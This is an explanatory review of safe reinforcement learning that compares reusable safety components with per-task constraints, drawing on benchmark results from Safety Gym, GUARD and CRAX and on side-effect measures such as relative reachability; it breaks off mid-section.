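# Can task-agnostic safety methods match task-specific constraints in reinforcement learning?

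## What do "task-agnostic" and "task-specific" mean, and what would count as a match?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high numerical score. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to avoid certain harms during learning, in use, or both. Designers often use task-specific constraints, writing a limit or penalty for each task and adjusting it until the behaviour is acceptable. A task-agnostic method instead builds a safety component once and attaches it to every later task, which would save a good deal of labour if the results were as good. The evidence for that is mixed. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) reported that one reusable safe policy matched task-specific penalties in a family of grid puzzles. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky,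 Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe behaviour carries over to new tasks less readily than skill does.

### The vocabulary, in a kitchen

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*. At each step it receives a *state*, which describes the situation (the positions of the arm and plates, and what the gripper is holding), and outputs an *action*, such as opening the gripper or moving the arm a few centimetres. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, or for assigning probabilities to the possible actions. The *environment dynamics* give the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. If the robot opens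 its gripper while holding a plate above a tiled floor, later states will very probably include a broken plate.

After each step the agent also receives a number, the *reward*. The *return* is the total reward over one attempt at the job, called an episode, often with later rewards discounted. A *task* is what the agent is rewarded for. Making a sandwich and clearing the table are two tasks in one environment, since the arm, the plates and gravity stay the same and only the reward changes. Slutzky and colleagues formalize this with a task symbol θ that appears in the reward function but not in the transition function. Kim and colleagues also assume that the safety constraints are the same for every task. This is plausible for a constraint against breaking plates but less so for one against moving them, because clearing the table requires moving every plate, while moving them is a nuisance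 when somebody is making a sandwich.

If neither reward function has a term for breakage, a robot that stacks plates carelessly and finishes sooner will earn at least as much as a careful one. To prevent this, a designer can add a *cost*, a second signal that counts unsafe events, e.g. 1 at any step in which a plate breaks and 0 otherwise. A *constraint* is a limit on that cost. The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J_r(π) among those whose expected total cost J_c(π) is at most a budget d. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways of stating the constraint, which differ widely. A budget on expected cost allows the robot to exceed it on some evenings as long as the average stays within it, whereas the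 stricter versions require the limit to hold with probability 1 at every step.

A designer may instead name a *failure set*, the states that the robot must never enter, such as any state with a broken plate. *Side effect* is a broader term for any change to the environment that the task did not call for and the reward does not penalise. It includes the broken plate, but also the scratched worktop and the fridge door left open, which perhaps nobody thought to list.

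### Three questions inside one word

"Task-agnostic" conflates three separate questions: whether the safety component uses the task's reward, whether someone must list the harms, and whether someone must retrain or rebuild the component when the environment changes, e.g. when the robot moves to a kitchen with a slippery counter.

A safety method can ignore the reward and still need a person to list the harms, or need retraining. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) gives the example of a cost function for "do not physically strike a human", which stays relevant whatever the agent is building. The cost function doesn't use the reward, but a person had to think of it. Since two tasks in the same environment differ only in their reward, a method is task-agnostic in the strict sense if it doesn't depend on the reward. Working without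 a list of harms or without retraining is a further advantage, but a method that needs both can still be reusable across tasks.

With a *reward penalty*, the designer trains the agent on r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is a fixed weight. The cost signal may be the same for every task, but the weight has to suit the reward. If a robot earns 1 point for each plate it clears and loses 0.5 for each plate it breaks, it gains 0.5 points whenever rushing makes it clear one more plate and break one more. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, drops this scheme because the balance between reward and cost is sensitive to the hand-chosen weight. Ray and colleagues traced the problem to the lack of a formula that designers could use before training to find the right weight for a desired level of safety.

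*Constrained optimisation* solves the CMDP directly. In its most common form, the designer sets the budget d, and the algorithm adjusts the weight, now called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) writes the update as λ ← λ + β(J_c − d), where β is a step size, so the multiplier rises while the agent is over budget. The cost and budget can carry over to another task, but the multiplier's value depends on the reward of the task used in training.

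*Side-effect measures* penalise change itself. Miret and colleagues describe two of them, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, as attempts to define side effects through reversible and irreversible changes in the state. The designer doesn't have to list specific harms, but must still decide how to measure change and how heavily to weigh it against the reward. Miret and colleagues propose a *reused safe policy*, which separates the side-effect signal from the task. One policy trains on that signal alone, and any later task policy is penalised for departing from the safe policy's action probabilities.

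A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to an unsafe event. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained one on a set of tasks and environments and used it to restrict the agent while it learned new ones. The researchers still had to define the unsafe events, such as a fall or a dropped object.

*Safety filters* sit between the policy and the motors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, divides a filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention, which replaces the unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) starts from a version in which the filter predicts the state an action would lead to and checks whether a fallback policy could get from there to a safe resting region without entering the failure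 set. If so, the action goes through; otherwise the fallback policy acts. In the kitchen example, the fallback might be to slow down and lower the plate onto the nearest surface. The task policy can be anything, and *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) allows for a controller designed "for arbitrary objectives". *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends the guarantee from failure sets to requirements about sequences of events, also under any task policy, provided someone has written the requirement in a formal language.

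| Method | Does the safety component use the task's reward? | Must someone list the harms? | Does a new environment call for retraining? | Knowledge it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Yes, through the weight | Yes | Yes, along with the policy | A cost signal and a weight that suits the reward |
| Constrained optimisation | Cost and budget: no. Multiplier: yes | Yes | Yes, policy and multiplier | A cost signal and an acceptable budget |
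| Side-effect measure | Measure: no. Its weight: yes | No | The definition may carry over; learned parts and the policy need retraining | A way to measure change and a standard of comparison |
| Reused safe policy | No, but its influence on each task policy has a weight | Not one by one, if a general side-effect signal exists | Not for modest changes in the one test so far described; otherwise probably | A side-effect signal during its own training |
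| Safety critic | Not as a training target, though the tasks behind its data affect it | Yes, as labels for unsafe events | Sometimes | Examples of unsafe events, or a safe place to collect them |
| Safety filter | No | Yes, as a failure set or formal requirement | Yes, if the dynamics or the failure set change | A model of the dynamics or a learned substitute, and a workable fallback |

Every row has an entry in the last column. Side-effect measures come closest to working without human judgement about harm, but they still require a judgement about which changes matter. Filters are the clearest example of a method that doesn't depend on the reward, but all three designs reviewed in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) require a system model, a safe set and a backup policy. *Physical AI* adds that a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the state, with justified bounds on their error. If a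 filter's estimate of a plate's position is off by 5 cm, it may approve a movement that knocks the plate over.

A constraint can permit different policies when the environment's dynamics change, which is easy to overlook because its wording can stay the same. Wachi and colleagues note that whether a policy satisfies a constraint often depends on the transition probabilities. For example, "break a plate in fewer than 1% of episodes" permits a smaller set of policies on a wet counter than on a dry one, even if the reward is identical.

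### The criteria for a match

A task-agnostic method matches a task-specific constraint if it achieves equal return and equal safety on tasks that nobody used for tuning. For the comparison to be fair, both must also receive equal tuning effort, and violations during training must count.

A match has to include return as well as cost, because a robot can avoid breaking plates by doing nothing. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports two baseline methods that would look excellent if judged on cost alone. They cut cost by 91% on a benchmark task but kept only 14% and 20% of the reward of an unconstrained agent.

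To judge whether two methods are equally safe, an evaluator must score both on the same set of harms. This is a particular difficulty for task-agnostic methods, because the evaluator has to list harms even if the method was designed to work without a list. For example, a side-effect method may have penalised moving chairs throughout training, while its task-specific rival had a cost only for broken plates. Average cost can also hide differences in safety. A robot that breaks one plate every tenth evening and a robot that breaks ten plates on one evening in a hundred both have a mean cost of 0.1 per evening, but most owners would not regard them as equally safe. *SHAPO* (2026), a method for safer exploration, therefore reports the distribution of cost over episodes as well as the mean. On two simulated walking tasks, the standard algorithms and their modified versions both reduced average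 cost, but only the modified versions consistently reduced the number of highest-cost episodes.

Testing on unseen tasks matters because tuning is a kind of training. A designer who tries twenty versions of a safety component on the sandwich task and keeps the best one has fitted it to that task, even if none of its code refers to the reward. Slutzky and colleagues keep the training and test tasks strictly separate. They could not have found their result otherwise, because agents learned to imitate safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks and differed only on the test tasks.

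Tuning the penalty weight λ for each task takes a lot of compute. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 fixed values of λ on each of eight benchmark tasks, with ten random seeds per value, and found that the best value depends heavily on the task and on the cost limit. Each task required 250 runs at roughly 23 processor-core hours each, or about 5,750 core-hours. Someone with ten tasks would have to repeat this work for each one, while the builder of a reusable component hopes to do it once. This saving is the main attraction of task-agnostic methods, but it also makes unfair comparisons easy. If a study sets one penalty weight for all tasks and calls the result the task-specific baseline, that baseline lacks the advantage of being tuned to each task. An even comparison gives both sides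 the same total number of runs and reports that number.

To measure violations during training, Ray and colleagues proposed the *cost rate*, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is 25 per episode, training episodes stayed within budget on average only if the cost rate is at most 0.025. They acknowledge that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. A reusable safety critic may help the robot break fewer plates on its second task because it learned from many broken plates on the first. Those earlier breakages belong in the total, perhaps divided among all the tasks that later benefit, unless they happened in a simulator, where they harm nobody.

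A claim that two methods match should also state in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and use enough seeds to rule out anything larger. Spoor and colleagues tested a task in which a simulated robot circles within boundaries, with a cost limit of 10. The best fixed weight had a return of 43.4 and one of the automatic update rules had a return of 41.3, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 5.1 over ten seeds. These results are compatible with either a tie or a small real gap, so they don't establish a match.

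### Why one pair of scores cannot settle a comparison

Suppose method A has return 90 and cost 30, and method B has return 80 and cost 20. One method *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. Neither dominates here, because A has the higher return but B is safer, with the lower cost.

A cost budget would decide between A and B, but the result depends on the budget. At a limit of 25, only B is admissible; at 35, both are, and A has the higher return; at 15, neither is. Ranking the methods by a single weighted score depends on the chosen weight and units, which are not properties of the methods. In *SafeOR-Gym*, a set of benchmarks from industrial planning, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) warn that merging reward and violations into one number can hide the trade-off. They therefore compute the score αR − (1 − α)C, where R and C are the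 rescaled reward and violation, for 101 values of α from 0 to 1. If we apply this score to A and B with returns and costs both divided by 100, A ranks higher when α is above 0.5 and B ranks higher when it is below. If costs are divided by 50 instead, the threshold moves to two thirds.

We could settle the matter by varying each method's own setting (the weight, the budget, or a filter's safety margin) and plotting return against cost at every value. The best attainable points form a *trade-off curve*, or Pareto frontier, on which no policy can gain return without more cost. Suppose A's designer tightens A until its cost falls to 20. If its return is then 85, A is the better method at that level of safety, and the original comparison simply used a laxer setting for A. If the return is 70, B is better there. The curves may also cross, in which case the choice depends on how much breakage the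 kitchen's owner will accept.

Real trade-off curves between return and cost vary in slope. Where the curve is steep, a slightly tighter limit greatly reduces return; where it is flat, extra safety barely reduces it. On Spoor and colleagues' circling task, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and almost flat above it, so two methods could show near-equal returns at costs of 50 and 150 and be far from equally safe. The best method can also change with the limit. On a task where the robot must press the correct button among several, only plain gradient updates of the multiplier kept within a limit of 10, with a return of 0.47. With a limit of 25, those updates led to a cost of 26.7, and a rule borrowed from industrial controllers performed best, with a return of 5.4 at a cost of 24.9. These margins are small compared with the spread between seeds, which was 8.4 for the cost of 24.9,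 but they support Spoor and colleagues' advice to test at several limits.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) illustrates the problem of A and B. On a simulated racing task, its new method, which uses a vision-language model to anticipate danger, kept cost within the budget with a return above 45, while a standard Lagrangian baseline earned about 64 but exceeded the budget. To test whether the new method was better or only stricter, the paper reran the baseline with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The baseline's return stayed near 63.8 and its cost between 40.7 and 46.5. The paper takes this as a sign that the new method lies off the baseline's return-cost curve. That reading is reasonable but not secure, because the test used only one seed and three budgets, and the baseline never reached the low-cost region, so its return there is unknown.

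## How well do constraints written for each task work across benchmark environments?

Task-specific constraints give very different results across environments, so the standard that a reusable safety method has to match also varies. The better algorithms usually keep average cost close to the budget, but their return within that budget ranges from almost as high as an unconstrained agent's to close to zero.

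### Three ways to solve a constrained problem

In symbols, the problem that a CMDP poses is

max J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

with expected return J_r, expected cost J_c and budget d as before. A designer who wants to limit several harms separately can give each its own cost and budget. Many definitions discount later costs in the same way as later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 500 steps into an episode counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start, so benchmark scores usually leave the discount out and count every unsafe step in full.

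The simplest solution is a reward penalty with a fixed weight on cost. Ray and colleagues note that a weight that eventually produces a safe policy may still let the agent behave unsafely while it learns. A weight that works on one task can also fail badly on another. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used a weight of 1 on eight simulated robot tasks, each with a cost budget of 25. At the easiest level, the agent's cost was 10.2 when it steered a simple robot to a series of goals, 1.0 when it ran as a humanoid under a speed limit, and 150.8 when it pushed a block into goals. The weight was stricter than necessary for steering and running, and far too weak for pushing. Because the weight was the same for every task, these results don't show how well a well-chosen penalty would perform.

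A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training, looks for a solution to

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The algorithm alternates between updating the multiplier from the average cost of recent episodes and improving the policy with the new value. Suppose the average cost is 60, the budget is 25 and the step size is 0.01. The multiplier then rises by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35. If it rises from 0.50 to 0.85, an action that earns 0.6 reward for one unit of cost is no longer worthwhile. If the average cost later falls to 15, the multiplier drops by 0.10. The multiplier can't go below zero, because a negative value would reward unsafe behaviour.

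The multiplier starts to fall only when cost is already below the budget, and this delay tends to make cost swing around the limit. PID Lagrangian methods, which are based on industrial controllers, also respond to the size and trend of the current error. In Tomilin and colleagues' runs, the PID version exceeded the budget less during training than the plain version on every task where either exceeded it.

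Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and three co-authors published in 2017, builds the constraint into each change of the policy. It extends Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an unconstrained algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. TRPO considers only new policies whose action probabilities are close to the current ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CPO also requires the predicted cost of the new policy to be within budget. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, write the condition as

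J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d,

where π_k is the current policy and γ is the discount factor. A_c(s, a) is the cost advantage, i.e. how much more cost follows from action a in state s than from the current policy's average choice there. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the expected advantage by 100. If the current cost is 20 and the budget is 25, the new policy's average cost advantage can be at most 0.05. If the current cost is 60, it has to be −0.35 or lower, which may be out of reach in one small step.

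Unlike Lagrangian methods, CPO has a theoretical bound on how far the cost can exceed the budget after an update. However, working versions of CPO use linear approximations of the objective and the cost and estimate both from samples, so the bound doesn't strictly hold in practice. CPO remains a common baseline, including in studies where a filter overrides the agent's unsafe actions.

### What the benchmark suites contain

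Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 because papers on safe exploration used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made results hard to compare. Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023 and is now, according to Tomilin and colleagues, the most widely used suite for safe control of simulated robots. GUARD added more kinds of robot and hazards that move towards the agent. CRAX runs both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor. The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one processor, while the equivalent runs on Safety-Gymnasium were estimated to take about a year.

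| Suite | Robots | Tasks | What incurs cost | Budget in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | A simple point robot, a car, a four-legged robot | Reach goals, press buttons, push a box | Hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects, wrong buttons | 25 per episode of 1,000 steps |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Includes the point robot, a four-legged ant and a humanoid | Navigation, running | Hazards, exceeding a speed limit | 25 in the tests by Tomilin and colleagues |
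| GUARD (2023) | Includes the point robot, a swimmer, walking and hopping robots, two arms, a drone | Reach goals, push a ball, chase targets, defend an area | Hazard zones on the ground and in the air, "ghosts" that pursue the robot | 0 |
| CRAX (2026) | The point robot, an ant, a humanoid, a six-legged spider, three planar runners, a two-link arm | Reach goals, circle, push a block, run, walk under a ceiling, walk with some feet raised, cross a path, reach with an arm | Hazards, boundaries, excess speed or height, forbidden foot contact | 25 per episode of 200 to 2,000 steps |

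Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step by default, whereas CRAX uses graded costs for some tasks. In CRAX's path-crossing task, for example, a foot that lands in the middle of a hazard zone incurs a higher cost than one that clips the edge. Both benchmarks have difficulty levels that add hazards or tighten the limits.

### Costs vary less than returns

The Safety Gym results are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that, contrary to expectation, CPO was much less safe in practice than TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, despite CPO's theoretical guarantee. Ray and colleagues averaged results over 18 environments and compared them with those of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard unconstrained algorithm. CPO achieved 78% of PPO's return, but its excess over the cost budget was 59% of PPO's. For TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, the figures were 33% and only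 2%. Ray and colleagues, who include CPO's lead author, attributed CPO's poor safety to approximation errors.

These averages differed greatly between robots. The Lagrangian version of TRPO earned 57% of PPO's return with the point robot, 37% with the car and 5% with the four-legged robot. Unconstrained agents had learned to walk with the same four-legged body, so the difficulty was learning to walk and avoid hazards together. CPO's excess cost was about 35% of PPO's with the point robot and the car, but 107% with the four-legged robot, slightly worse than with no constraint.

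Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast on GUARD's larger set of robots. CPO and a close variant earned returns near those of unconstrained TRPO but struggled to stay safe with complicated bodies, whereas Lagrangian methods were safer but earned lower returns. GUARD also includes methods that correct each action the policy proposes. These correction methods did well on both return and safety with robot arms, where Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task. On legged robots, the Lagrangian methods were the safest, and the correction methods had trouble learning safe behaviour, particularly with the ant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that safety cost is harder to predict when a body has many moving parts.

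The CRAX tables are more precise, with ten seeds per result and 500 million training steps per run. They omit CPO but include FOCOPS, which also limits how far each update can move the policy. P3O uses a penalty that grows while the agent is over its cost budget, and CRPO alternates between steps that raise reward and steps that lower cost. The table gives Tomilin and colleagues' results on four tasks at the easiest level, as return / cost.

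| Algorithm | Point robot, reach goals | Point robot, push a block | Humanoid, speed limit | Spider, two feet raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 36.6 / 100.4 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 5,376 / 1,153 | 16.8 / 59.5 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 27.1 / 10.2 | 26.9 / 150.8 | 2,221 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 23.0 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 34.3 / 24.9 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 15.5 / 9.6 |
| PPO, PID Lagrangian | 34.0 / 24.9 | 17.2 / 19.9 | 2,416 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 12.4 |
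| P3O | 33.6 / 25.2 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 1,626 / 19.3 | 16.6 / 12.1 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 / 25.1 | 64.3 / 24.4 | 228 / 3.1 | 0.4 / 1.6 |
| CRPO | 33.2 / 24.8 | 17.3 / 25.0 | 2,824 / 29.0 | 9.4 / 6.7 |

FOCOPS's performance in one environment was a poor guide to its performance in another. When the point robot pushed a block, FOCOPS earned almost exactly the same return as the unconstrained agent at about a ninth of the cost. Under the humanoid's speed limit, it earned less than a tenth of the Lagrangian agent's return, and the spider barely moved. A researcher's decision to use FOCOPS would therefore have depended on whether they tested it on the point robot or on walking robots.

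On the eight tasks at this level, six different algorithms each came first at least once, meaning they had the highest return with a cost below 25. One of them was plain PPO, which stayed within the cost limit when a humanoid had to walk under a high ceiling, because the limit there was too loose to matter. Over all three levels, P3O came first in 8 of 24 cases and FOCOPS in 6. The plain Lagrangian method came first in only 2, though it stayed within the limit in 96% of cases, more than any other algorithm.

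That reliability often came with much lower returns. As the goal-reaching task became harder, the Lagrangian agent's return fell from 34.3 to 16.7 and then to 7.0, while FOCOPS had returns of 73.3 and 63.6 on the two harder levels, with costs of 24.6 and 26.6. When the spider had to keep four feet off the floor, every method that met the budget had a return of 0.1 or less, compared with 15.6 for PPO. P3O ranks first on that task with a return of 0.1, although its spider had hardly learned to walk.

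A strict pass mark also exaggerates some differences in safety. On the easiest goal-reaching task, FOCOPS had the best return of any algorithm but failed with a cost of 25.1, and the Lagrangian method won with 24.9. At the middle level, the PID method failed on half the tasks, but its worst cost was 26.5. The fixed penalty failed on five of the eight, and its cost in the pushing task was 333. The main advantage of an adaptive multiplier is that it brings cost close to the chosen budget on very different tasks without anyone having to find the right weight, and treating 26.5 and 333 as equal failures hides this.

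Final costs also leave out budget violations during training, which could be dangerous on a real robot. Tomilin and colleagues measured the average overshoot for four of the constrained methods on the easiest tasks. P3O learned fastest on average but exceeded the budget by the most, and with the humanoid its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. The Lagrangian and PID agents also exceeded the budget on that task, although all of them finished with costs below 25.

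### How tuning changes the ranking

The ranking on the pushing task depends heavily on PPO's clip parameter, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of an action and has nothing to do with safety. Tomilin and colleagues used 0.3 in their main comparison. When they lowered it to 0.1, the Lagrangian agent's return rose from 25.3 to 81.2, and the PID and P3O agents improved by similar amounts. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the parameter, had a return of about 50 in the same set of runs. Its clear lead on that task was therefore largely a result of the other agents' poor settings. The three PPO-based agents' costs hardly changed and stayed within one unit of the budget.

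The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much. On the easiest ceiling task, SAC, which reuses old experience, scored 4,988 with a Lagrange multiplier, while PPO scored 2,719 with the same kind of multiplier. Both stayed within budget.

The main results also suggest weak settings. On the middle level of the goal-reaching task, unconstrained PPO earned a return of 30.0, less than half of what FOCOPS earned under a constraint. Removing a constraint can't lower the best achievable return, so PPO must have finished far below what it could have achieved. The tuning experiments didn't cover that level, and the cause may be something else, but the unconstrained score clearly isn't an upper limit that can be used to measure how much a safety constraint reduces return.

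Results can be just as sensitive to the safety mechanism's own parameters. PPO-Sauté tells the agent how much of its cost budget remains and discounts that budget over time. On the easiest goal-reaching task, with a budget of 25, a discount of 0.95 led to a return of 36.9 and a cost of 99.8, far over budget. With a discount of 0.999, the agent stayed within budget at a cost of 0.2 but failed at the task, with a return of −0.6.

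Chance differences between runs add to the uncertainty. With three seeds, the number that Ray and colleagues used, the 95% confidence interval in CRAX extended on average about 40% either side of the mean. With ten seeds, it extended about 5% on the easiest tasks and still 30% on the hardest, including the pushing task. More worryingly, three runs sometimes agreed by chance and gave a narrow interval that later runs contradicted.

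None of these suites' main comparisons used settings tuned separately for each task. Ray and colleagues tuned by hand for each class of algorithm and warned that the results might not represent the best each could do. Zhao and colleagues tuned each method's own parameters and kept the others the same, and Tomilin and colleagues used one configuration for all their tasks. The published scores therefore probably understate what a designer could achieve by tuning for a single task. On the pushing task, changing one number produced a score of 81.2, so a reusable method that matched the Lagrangian agent's 26.6 would still be far behind.

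### Held-out tasks and shared costs

In all three sets of experiments, researchers scored each agent in the environment where it had trained. Safety Gym rearranges its goals and hazards at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. This is a useful test of generalisation to new layouts, but they come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the task stays the same. Ray and colleagues didn't split the layouts into training and test sets, although they noted that the software makes this easy.

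Ray and colleagues proposed an experiment much closer to the question of reuse, but left it for future work. An agent would train on one task, then move to another with the same safety requirements and a different reward, and researchers would check whether it forgot the constraint while adapting to the new goal.

Tomilin and colleagues tested two forms of transfer. In one, agents trained on the three difficulty levels in order. In the other, an agent first learned the hardest level without a constraint, then continued training with a safe algorithm. Starting from the unconstrained policy helped a two-legged walker cross a path of hazards, where agents trained directly had been too cautious to use their budget. With the robot arm, every constrained method except FOCOPS ended up over budget when started this way, apparently because unsafe habits were hard to unlearn. Neither experiment held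 out a task, since all of these agents also trained at the level where they were tested, so the results provide little evidence about zero-shot transfer.

It is also questionable whether the costs in these suites are task-specific. Safety Gym assigns the same cost for entering a hazard zone whether the robot is looking for a goal or pushing a box. CRAX likewise uses the same collision and proximity cost formulas in its goal-reaching and pushing tasks. Since many tasks share these hazard signals, only the trained policy and its multiplier are specific to the task.

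In Safety Gym's button task, the robot has to press whichever button is currently highlighted, and pressing any other button incurs a cost. Pressing the same button can therefore be a success or a violation at different times, so a cost function has to know the current goal to distinguish them.

Several of CRAX's walking tasks, by contrast, reward forward movement in much the same way and differ mainly in what they forbid and which robot they use. The agent must walk under a ceiling, walk with some feet raised or cross a path of hazards. If a task is defined by its reward, these are closer to one task under several constraints than to several tasks. A method that did well on all of them would show that it can handle different constraints, which is valuable but isn't evidence that one constraint works for different rewards.

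CRAX even uses the same cost budget, 25, for every task, although episodes range from 200 steps for the arm to 2,000 for the humanoid's run. If each unsafe step had a cost of 1, the arm could violate the constraint on one step in eight and the humanoid on one in eighty. Nobody appears to have asked how much arm contact or speeding would be acceptable. The benchmarks are best understood as tests of task-specific training under a shared cost and a conventional budget, and they can't show how well a constraint would work if an expert had written it carefully for one task.

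The agents can also identify hazards more easily than a real robot could. In Safety Gym, each simulated distance sensor detects only one kind of object, so the robot receives its hazards already labelled. Tomilin and colleagues replaced such readings with camera images. On three tasks, returns fell and agents had more difficulty staying within budget. On the other five, no algorithm learned a meaningful policy from images, not even the one without a constraint. Finally, the costs cover only harms that a designer thought of, unlike those in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles for studying side effects.

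### What a budget on expected cost permits

Safety Gym allows a more extreme version of the earlier example of ten broken plates in one evening, because the cost of an episode can reach 1,000. A robot that avoids every hazard in 39 episodes and spends all of the fortieth inside one has an average cost of exactly 25, which satisfies the constraint. The cost also doesn't reflect severity, because Ray and colleagues merged all violations into a single signal that is 1 whenever anything unsafe happens. Touching a vase once therefore counts the same as colliding once with a fast-moving object.

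There are stricter formulations. A chance constraint limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during an episode. Wachi and colleagues explain how it relates to an expected-cost budget through an inequality:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E(number of unsafe steps).

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, an expected-cost budget of 0.01 guarantees that the probability of any violation in an episode is at most 1%. The usual benchmark budget of 25 doesn't limit how often episodes contain violations, because it only guarantees that this probability is at most 25, and no probability exceeds 1. A designer who wants such a limit from an expected-cost constraint needs a budget well below 1.

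An almost-sure constraint is stricter, requiring total cost to stay within the budget in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. Wachi and colleagues note that such constraints usually reduce reward. They can also be hard to meet in practice. Sauté, the budget-tracking method mentioned above, uses this kind of constraint, but it didn't lead to safer agents under the settings in CRAX, where its average cost was below 25 in only a quarter of the 24 cases.

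In many applications, some cost is acceptable, so a budget above zero makes sense. A warehouse robot that occasionally brushes a rubber barrier does little damage, and one that never risks contact may take a long detour on every trip. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. Tomilin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car among unpredictable pedestrians, where perfect safety may be unattainable in some situations, and contrast it with the control of a nuclear reactor, which leaves no margin for error. A budget is harder to accept for the car than for the warehouse robot, because it partly covers injuries to people. A designer could set one budget for minor contact and a separate, much stricter constraint for collisions with people. The CMDP allows this, but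 these experiments merge all costs into one.

A target of zero also has technical drawbacks. When d = 0, each update changes the multiplier by the step size times the cost. Because the cost is never negative, the multiplier can rise after each accident but never fall, however safe the agent becomes. Zhao and colleagues set the target to zero for every safe method in GUARD, which may partly explain why their Lagrangian agents had such low returns with complicated robots. CPO and the Lagrangian methods still had difficulty eliminating violations. With CRAX's budgets of 15, 25 and 35, the Lagrangian agent adjusted its cost to each limit. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced its return by considerably more than loosening the budget from 25 to 35 raised it.

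## Can an agent avoid harms that nobody listed?

A complete list of harms is hard to write because almost any action has effects that the task doesn't call for. In some tests, side-effect measures have greatly reduced unlisted harms, though the loss of reward varied widely between tasks.

A penalty on change has to leave room for the changes that the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a vase with an omelette. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. They therefore subtract the penalty from the reward instead of forbidding change outright:

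total reward = r − β d(c; b).

Here d measures how far the current state c has departed from a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and β weights the penalty. With a suitable β, the reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the benefit of saving a few steps by walking through the vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

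### Counting lost options

One simple choice for d is the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. This penalises irreversible actions, but the penalty reaches its maximum at the first one. Once a robot has broken one vase, it can break ninety-nine more at no extra penalty. The same happens if its task requires breaking eggs, since breaking a vase as well adds no further penalty.

*Relative reachability* instead asks how many other states the agent can still get to. Krakovna and colleagues define R(x; s) as a number between 0 and 1 that is high if the agent can get from x to s quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty is the average loss over all states:

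d(c; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, so that there are eight possible combinations, and suppose that the time needed to reach a state doesn't matter. With all the vases intact, the robot can still bring about any of the eight. After it breaks one vase, only four remain, and the penalty is 0.5. After the second the penalty is 0.75, and after the third 0.875. The measure does distinguish one broken vase from three, although each further vase adds less than the one before.

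The calculation requires the reachability of every state from every other state. A world with 1,000 states has about a million such pairs, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure isn't practical for anything more complex than small grid worlds.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) for cases in which the designer has given the agent a faulty reward and will want to correct it later. The agent should still be able to do well on the correct reward, whatever that turns out to be. Nobody can write that reward down yet, so AUP measures lost options with a few *auxiliary rewards* as stand-ins and penalises any change in the agent's ability to earn them.

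In the version used for larger environments, the agent trains on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

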